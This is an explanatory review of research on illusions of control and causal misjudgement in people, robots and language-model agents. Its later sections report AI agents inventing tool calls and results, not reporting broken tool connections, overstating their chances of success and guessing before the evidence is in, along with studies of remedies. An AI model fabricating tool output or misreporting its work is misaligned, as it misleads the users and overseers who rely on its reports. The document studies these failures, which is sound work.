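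Participants claimed control in 88% of the rounds in which they had it and 36% of those in which they didn't. They made more false claims when the replayed movement matched their own. Yon and colleagues compared two models of these judgments. In the first, judgments depended only on the match between hand and dot. The second added an initial bias toward claiming control. The first model explained about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly people overclaimed, and adding the bias didn't significantly improve it.

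This shows that an agent can have illusions of control without an inflated view of its powers. Sensitivity to chance matches may not be the whole explanation, because another simulation based on it produced a bias only about a third as strong as the real one.

### Working out who is in control

Judging one's influence is harder when someone else's actions might explain the same outcome. *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 103 participants, who each believed they were playing with another person but were actually playing with a learning program. In each round, both players chose one of two options and then shared a reward or a loss.

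Only one player's choice counted at a time, and control switched between players every 20 to 30 rounds without notice. For the player in control, the better option gave a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Every few rounds, participants had to say who was in control. They were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues compared 31 models of these judgments. The best one uses Bayes' rule:

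$$P(\text{self}\mid\text{outcome})=\frac{L_{\text{self}}\,P(\text{self})}{L_{\text{self}}\,P(\text{self})+L_{\text{other}}\,P(\text{other})}$$

Here $L_{\text{self}}$ is the probability of the outcome given the player's own choice, if the player is in control, and $L_{\text{other}}$ is the same for the partner. Suppose a player who thinks each of them is equally likely to be in control sees a reward. From experience, the player expects their own choice to bring a reward 80% of the time and the partner's choice 40% of the time. The probability that the player is in control then rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the partner's choice would also have brought a reward 80% of the time, the probability would stay at 50%, even though the player's own choice fitted the outcome just as well.

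People departed from this rule by giving their own choice too much weight after a reward and too little after a loss. Those who overweighted their choice more after rewards also tended to claim control more often when their partner had it (correlation 0.39). But they tended to make better choices in the second half of the periods when they were in control (correlation 0.26). Kim and colleagues suggest that the bias helps people notice sooner that control has returned, and that people who think they are in control make more use of what they know about the options.

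The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the differences between people, and in the first half of those periods the correlation was −0.18, though that could be chance. The task also didn't penalize players for the illusion, since their choices had no effect while the partner was in control.

### When assuming control pays

A bias toward assuming control can help an agent because experience often corrects an overestimate but not an underestimate. Suppose pulling a lever costs $1 and a working lever returns $10. If one lever in five works, pulling an untested one earns 0.2 × $10 − $1 = $1 on average. An agent that thinks only one in 20 works will never pull one and never find out that it is wrong. An agent that thinks nine in ten work will start pulling levers and can lower its estimate when many of them fail.

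Yon and colleagues cite models in which pessimists miss rewards in this way but agents that overestimate their control don't. They also cite simulations of evolution in which overconfident creatures do better, particularly where mistakes do little harm. An accurate agent would do at least as well as the optimist with the lever, so the argument supports optimism only as a remedy for giving up too early.

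The illusion also makes people persist. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, participants who saw a light bulb come on more often felt more in control of it, and those who felt more in control kept going longer as the rewards shrank. Whether that helps depends on what they are doing. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which people with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can cause panic. They panicked less if they had a dial they believed could lower the level, though the dial did nothing.

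Some slot machines have a button that seems to stop the reels, but the machine determines the result when the reels start to spin. A player who feels that the button gives them control may keep losing money, much as the smokers with restraint bias kept a cigarette too close.

### A clock mistaken for an action

Programs can also calculate Δp, but because it measures correlation, a confounder can make it a badly wrong measure of influence. Suppose a clock turns a light on every second minute, and a program's routine happens to press a disconnected button in exactly those minutes. The light is on in every minute with a press and off in every minute without one, so Δp is 1. If the program pressed at random times instead, Δp would fall to about 0.

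Tsiokos calls a similar modelling error the *schedule trap*. It is the mistake in the toy system from the first section, where a model labels an outside schedule as the agent's action. The formula for empowerment shows why the mistake can go unnoticed:

$$\text{Emp}(s_0)=\max_{p(\alpha)} I(\alpha;Y)$$

Here α is a sequence of actions starting from state $s_0$, *Y* is the outcome, and *I* is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of how it usually acts.

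To calculate empowerment, a modeler lists the outcome probabilities for every action sequence. If every list is the same, the outcome carries no information about the action and empowerment is 0. But the formula takes the modeler's list of actions as given. If the modeler wrongly lists the schedule's two settings as actions, the result is 1 bit, and the mistake can't be detected from the calculation. By comparison, a working button that raised the chance of a light from 25% to 75% would have a Δp of 0.5 and give the agent about 0.19 bits.

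Testing one action at a time can lead to the opposite error, underestimating control, because some control appears only over several steps. In another of Tsiokos's toy systems, the effect of moving left or right depends on when the agent moves. With one move, the agent has 1.05 bits of control, the same as in a version where timing doesn't matter. With two moves, it has 1.66 bits, compared with 1.12 in the other version.

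### Varying one's own actions at random

A robot may receive dozens of measurements without any information about which ones its actions affect. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proposes Interventional Boundary Discovery, a method that identifies these measurements by making the robot act at random.

They first show why watching the robot's ordinary behaviour isn't enough. In their example, *C* is a hidden common cause, *a* is the action, *s* is a variable that responds to the action, and *d* is a *distractor*, a variable that the action can't affect:

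$$a=C+\xi,\qquad s=\beta a+\eta,\qquad d=C+\varepsilon$$

β is the strength of the action's effect, and the remaining Greek letters are independent noise. For example, a sailor might adjust the sail to the wind, *C*. A flag on the shore, *d*, also follows the wind. The boat's heading, *s*, depends on the sail and the waves.

Suppose β is 1, the wind has a variance of 1, the noise in the sail and the flag each has a variance of 0.1, and the waves have a variance of 2. The sail's position then has a correlation of 0.91 with the flag but only 0.60 with the heading. A program that ranked variables by their correlation with the action would put the flag first, and more data would not change the ranking. If the sailor set the sail at random, its correlation with the flag would disappear, but the heading would still respond to it.

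Interventional Boundary Discovery begins with 80 runs of 200 steps under a simple wave-like pattern of actions and another 80 under random actions. For each variable, it measures the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps, since some effects take time to appear. A variable counts as controllable if a statistical test shows that its behaviour differs between the two sets of runs by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests. The robot then learns its task using only those variables.

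Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, adding up to 100 distractors to the real measurements. Some of the distractors imitated the real variables, and others drifted as a run progressed. Here are the average scores with 50 distractors:

| Task | All variables | Selected by correlation with actions | Selected by random actions | Only the real variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
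| Run | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| Spin an object | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Walk | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Hop | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

(The third column uses mutual information, which also detects relationships that aren't straight lines.)

The researchers count 11 of 12 settings in which a robot using the method matched one given only the real variables, including hopping, where both failed. The walking robot had 24 real variables. Without the method, it coped with 50 distractor variables, but with 100 its score fell to 414, compared with 842 with the method.

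Another test introduced a real confounder, a hidden process that disturbed the robot's actions and also drove 12 distractors. Selection by mutual information wrongly accepted an average of 8.5 of the 12. The new method was equally accurate whether or not the confounder disturbed the robot's actions. It could also detect variables that were only about 5% under the robot's control.

The method requires a robot that can safely act at random, which is easier in a simulation than on a road. It also assumes that the robot's influence stays the same throughout the test, so it wouldn't suit a game like Kim and colleagues', where control changes hands. It compares only how much a variable fluctuates, so it can miss an action that shifts the variable's average. Liu and colleagues recommend an additional test for such shifts.

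### Discarding what the agent cannot affect

Other programs learn a *representation*, a compressed description of their observations, that omits whatever their actions don't affect. A common method is *inverse dynamics*, which trains a network to infer an action from the observations before and after it. The position of a robot's arm helps identify the action, but leaves blowing in the background don't, so training doesn't reward the network for representing them.

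But the flag on the shore would help too, because it reveals the wind that the sailor was responding to. Liu and colleagues tested a version of inverse dynamics that looks several steps ahead, and it did better than simple correlation. It also beat using all the variables on three of four tasks. But on the reaching task, two of the six variables it selected were distractors, and the robot scored 28, compared with 929 when the variables were selected using random actions. With the hidden confounder, the method wrongly accepted 3.4 of the 12 distractors on average.

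An agent that discards every variable it can't control may lose information it needs to choose an action, even if it identifies those variables perfectly. A driver, for example, can't change a traffic light or dry a wet road, but has to see both to drive safely. Liu and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this problem because the distractors in them never affected the task.

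## Planning errors in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running code or clicking a link, reads the result and chooses again. These agents sometimes repeat actions that have stopped working, overestimate their chances of success, or report results that no tool gave them. Some of these failures happen because the agent misjudges what it can influence, but an agent can also fail because it misreads a result, copies a poor example or overrates its own skill.

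### When the key stops working

Suppose an agent has learned that a key opens a chest, but this time turning the key does nothing. The key may have jammed, in which case trying again could work, or the lock may have changed so that the key will never open it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game around this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. On 95% of chests, the key works 80% of the time and a hammer does nothing. On the other 5%, the key never works and the hammer always does.

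After *k* failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^k}$$

The probability π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 44%. An ideal agent therefore switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. The player in these games hedged, switching to the hammer with probability π(*k*) instead of always making the better choice. The models learned to hedge too. The researchers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning:

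| Failures so far | Better choice | Chose the hammer before reinforcement learning | Chose it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | Hammer | 56% | 77% |

The first models judged correctly what the key could do, since their choices matched the true odds almost exactly. But they had copied a player who didn't act decisively on those odds. With one attempt left after two failures, they win 47% of the time, compared with 52% after reinforcement learning and 57% for the ideal agent.

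Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect when the recorded players rarely switched in time. It compares groups of attempts at the same chest, so the agent can learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and wins. When the recorded players switched after two failures in at most one decision in 232, the agent did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. Training also reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

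A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch when the expected number of groups with a winning switch was about 35. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original amount. The agents that didn't learn the switch underestimated their influence because they rarely tried the action that would have corrected the estimate.

### Agents that repeat themselves

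Larger models also repeat failed actions. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models could find a path from one Wikipedia page to another. Gemini 3 Pro returned to earlier pages in 13% of easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. On tasks of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both returned to earlier pages 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of those cases and Llama in 17%. *TIDE* (2026) found the same behavior in most of the models it tested and linked it to overconfidence.

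An agent that keeps repeating an action doesn't necessarily expect it to work. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tried to open a mechanical lockbox, and success was rarer where such loops were more common (correlation −0.69). When a joint doesn't move, the model sees the same scene again, so nothing new prompts a different action. Loops were less common when there were errors in what the model saw. Such errors give no information about which joints move, so at least some of the loops probably came from the way models continue repetitive text.

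Agents can also keep repeating actions after training on good examples. *Align While Search* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on finding objects in homes with different layouts. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, compared with 50% for a method that tracked where the object might be. Training on expert searches didn't eliminate the repetition.

Misdiagnosed failures are clearer evidence that agents misjudge what they can influence. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes tasks in which the situation changes while the agent is working. Some agents retried a blocked route. Others mistook a policy lockout for an error in their own request and tried to correct the request, though no rewording could have lifted the lockout. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models knew that some problems might be impossible but rarely recognised the ones that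 were. They also tended not to inspect the state before acting, even when they could.

More elaborate prompting didn't help in those tests. The most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. The paper instead recommends a validator, a program that blocks actions whose preconditions don't hold. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes such a check, which inspects each action before it runs and notifies the agent when it blocks one, so the agent can try something else. The check sometimes blocks a valid action, but that is easier to fix than an unnoticed bad edit. It can stop an agent from trying to open a door that isn't there, but it would not stop the gamble between a rare win and a common loss, because gambling is a valid action.

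### Beliefs that observations don't change

An agent looking for a knife may see one on the counter and keep searching. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied 100 such cases in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. To measure a belief, they asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key was in the box, and calculated the difference between the scores it gave to the two answers. They then subtracted the difference they got when they asked the same question without any history.

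Before acting, the agents had no strong belief about the fact in question. After acting, but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly toward the wrong answer, and seeing the result changed their belief only slightly. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. It resembles self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about something it hasn't observed. But the theory of self-delusion doesn't explain why the agents' belief barely changed after they observed the fact.

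The researchers then added a true description of the environment to the agent's history. The measured beliefs became correct and the agents completed more of the tasks, whether they had learned from demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. False beliefs had therefore probably limited their performance, though the description may also have contained other useful information.

As a practical remedy, Wang and colleagues had agents write down what they expected to see, compare it with what they saw, and then revise a written summary of the situation. Success rates on tasks unlike those in training were:

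| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, with prompting only | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

When DeepSeek V3.2 reflected several times instead, it used more words but completed only 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more.

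False beliefs explain only some bad choices. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, gave models 19,663 situations and asked separately for the best next action and for facts, such as whether the last action had worked or whether the rules permitted another. Most were fast models that pick from a list without writing out any reasoning. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. The share was highest for GPT-6.1, the only reasoning model, which chose the correct action 88% of the time.

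The agents often lacked a plan. In ALFWorld, telling one fast model the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while none of the sets of facts it was given raised it by more than 5. However, the questions didn't cover what each possible action would lead to, so some of these errors could still involve agents misjudging what they can influence.

### Lessons from bad luck

Many agents write themselves lessons after a task and read them before the next one. If a good decision fails by chance, the lesson may attribute the failure to the decision. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with pairs of tools. In records of at least 180 runs of each tool, the better one worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In some cases, the better tool had failed when the previous agent used it. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the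 lesson and the full records, then chose a tool.

Across 11 models, readers given the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Readers given an irrelevant note instead did so 0.4% of the time, even though they also knew about the failure. The lesson itself led readers to change tools because of a failure that was bad luck.

Changing tools was clearly an error only where the records stated that failures were independent. In those cases, the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 where the records did not specify this and a failure could have indicated a new fault. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, showed a clear effect overall, while five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or none.

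Nakayashiki found little sign of the reverse mistake, in which an agent copies a choice that succeeded by luck, as a return-conditioned policy would. After a lucky success with the worse tool, the estimated effect of the lesson was only 0.2 percentage points, though Nakayashiki cautions that this doesn't show such lessons are harmless. Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Asking the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the share of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

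### False causes and slot machines

Researchers have also given models the contingency tasks that produce illusions of control in people. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) described between 20 and 100 cases in which an outcome was equally common with and without a supposed cause, and asked for a rating from 0 to 100. A 2025 paper with the same title used medical cases. In one example, 40% of patients recovered whether or not they took a pill. All three models tested in the 2025 paper tended to infer that the treatment worked.

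A scale that starts at 0 may exaggerate the bias, as it may in the experiments on people. The models judged records of other people's treatments, so their mistake was about causes in general, not about their own influence.

In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), agents acted and then proposed which variables their actions had affected. Only about 11% of the links a Qwen model proposed were right, even though its prompt asked it to think causally. Of its roughly 82 false links, 32 pointed to readouts that moved in step with something else, as a barometer does with the weather. The agent did better when a separate rule checked each proposal against the observed change before storing it in memory.

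*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) looked for the illusion of control in what models wrote while playing a simulated slot machine. The phrases it treated as signs of the illusion included claims that a strategy was working and talk of beating the machine. Some models used such phrases when they could vary their bets and had a goal to reach. But a model may have picked up these phrases from human gamblers, and a player can have a strategy for sizing bets without expecting to influence the reels. Asking the model for the odds of the next spin would be a better test.

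### Forecasts of success

Agents usually expect to do better than they do. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that worked |
|---|---|---|
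| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

By this point the solution was finished and the reviewer could not change it, so the error was about the quality of the work rather than the reviewer's control over it. Forecasts made before the work began are more relevant to planning, and Gemini's averaged 99%.

Forecasts made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three quarters was done, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. An agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have been as likely to abandon a task it was going to complete as one it was going to fail.

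Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered estimates equally for good and bad solutions. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates cut the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad solutions, but the difference could be due to chance.

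The size of the error varies a lot between models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances of completing them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested on 1,140 short programming tasks overestimated its success, but most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve. Those models have some knowledge of their limits but set their estimates too high overall, like an agent that knows it can't control a gamble but misjudges the odds.

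### Invented tool results

When an agent calls a tool, it chooses the query and the tool determines the result, but some agents write both themselves. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an assistant for metal 3D printing that normally gets its numbers from a separate prediction program. The researchers ran it 725 times without a working connection to its tools, and it never reported the problem. In 80.4% of runs it wrote out a tool call that never took place, and in 17.5% it also made up the result, in one case with a confidence interval.

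When a language model makes up a tool's result, it supplies a value that only the environment can determine. This is the closest match in language models to a planner that treats chance outcomes as its own choices. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that, among runs that ended with a wrong answer, fabrication rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The surrounding software can contribute to the error. Commercial models had 469 wrong-answer runs in which no tool ran, and in 462 of them the model wrote its tool request and its final answer in a single output. The software accepted the answer and ended the task before the tool could run, so the answer stated whatever result the model had predicted.

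A program that stopped the model after each request would prevent that particular error. Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls.

Stopping the model doesn't help if the tool runs but returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested that case and found that models often made up a value. This depended mainly on whether the tool's reply was marked as a failure. The instructions that worked best gave the model an alternative to answering. Filtering the output is less reliable. AgentAM's filter looks for typical signs of an invented result. With a plainer prompt, 90% of answers to requests for predictions still contained unsupported numbers or advice, but the filter blocked only 12% of answers.

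### Answers to Newcomb's problem

Models now understand the problems on which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. The standard test is DTBench, by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 that ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing would score 40% on the first set. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

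When asked for their opinion on Newcomb's problem, models tend to favor taking one box. Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to do so. In an informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, all seven models tested took one box, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Six of them also answered the smoking lesion problem, and all six said they would smoke.

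Those two answers fit functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have run. They also fit an evidential reasoner who accepts the tickle defence for smoking but not for Newcomb's problem. They don't fit the simplest evidential reasoner, who would give up smoking, or a causal reasoner, who would take both boxes.

The models' responses to a smaller prize suggest that they weren't simply choosing by expected value. In one version of the test, the prize was $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $991 on average and taking both is worth $1,010, so even an evidential reasoner should take both. Taking one box makes sense only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok worked out both values and still took one box.

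None of this shows that the models misjudge their influence, because philosophers also disagree about the right answer. The answers also don't show how a model would act. jacktlab's *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes a similar test from 2025 and warns that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### Does further training remove the errors?

Douglas and colleagues predict self-delusion and incoherence in a model trained only to predict human text, and expect further training on the model's own actions to reduce both. Their experiments used small models and simple games, so the evidence about large language models is mostly indirect.

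Self-delusion would produce invented tool results, because in most recorded text a request to a tool is followed by an answer. Training assistants on their own outputs has not stopped them from inventing results. Excessive trust in its own work would be another sign of self-delusion in a model, but Kaddour and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than other models' solutions, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions higher than its own.

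The forecasts seem to be evidence against incoherence, since an incoherent agent should underestimate what it will later do, and these models overestimate it. But a model's stated forecasts need not match how it chooses plans. It could state a 77% chance of success and still avoid an ambitious plan. A direct test would have a model choose between two plans and then carry out the one it rejected, to see whether that plan would have been the better choice.

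The best evidence that reinforcement learning helps comes from the key and the hammer. When the early models already switched often enough, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap between their rewards and the best possible. Douglas and colleagues' proof requires the model to give every action some probability at the start, but the failed runs show that a very small probability may not be enough in practice.

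What the reward measures also matters. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents looked for an object under one of four cups. After lifting two cups without finding it, an agent should lift a third. Many guessed instead, even just after writing that two cups were still possible. Depending on the model and task, agents answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possible answers. They knew the answer was still open, so they were not mistaken about what a guess could settle.

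Rewarding correct final answers lowered accuracy on average. A lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer based on evidence. Sin and colleagues instead calculated, at every step, which answers the evidence still allowed, and rewarded the agent for continuing to look until only one remained. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and task, by 17.1% on average. On turns where the agents had too little evidence and had listed several possibilities, they now answered at most 2.2% of the time. Their answers were no more accurate than before when they had the same amount of evidence, but they had learned to gather more of it before answering.
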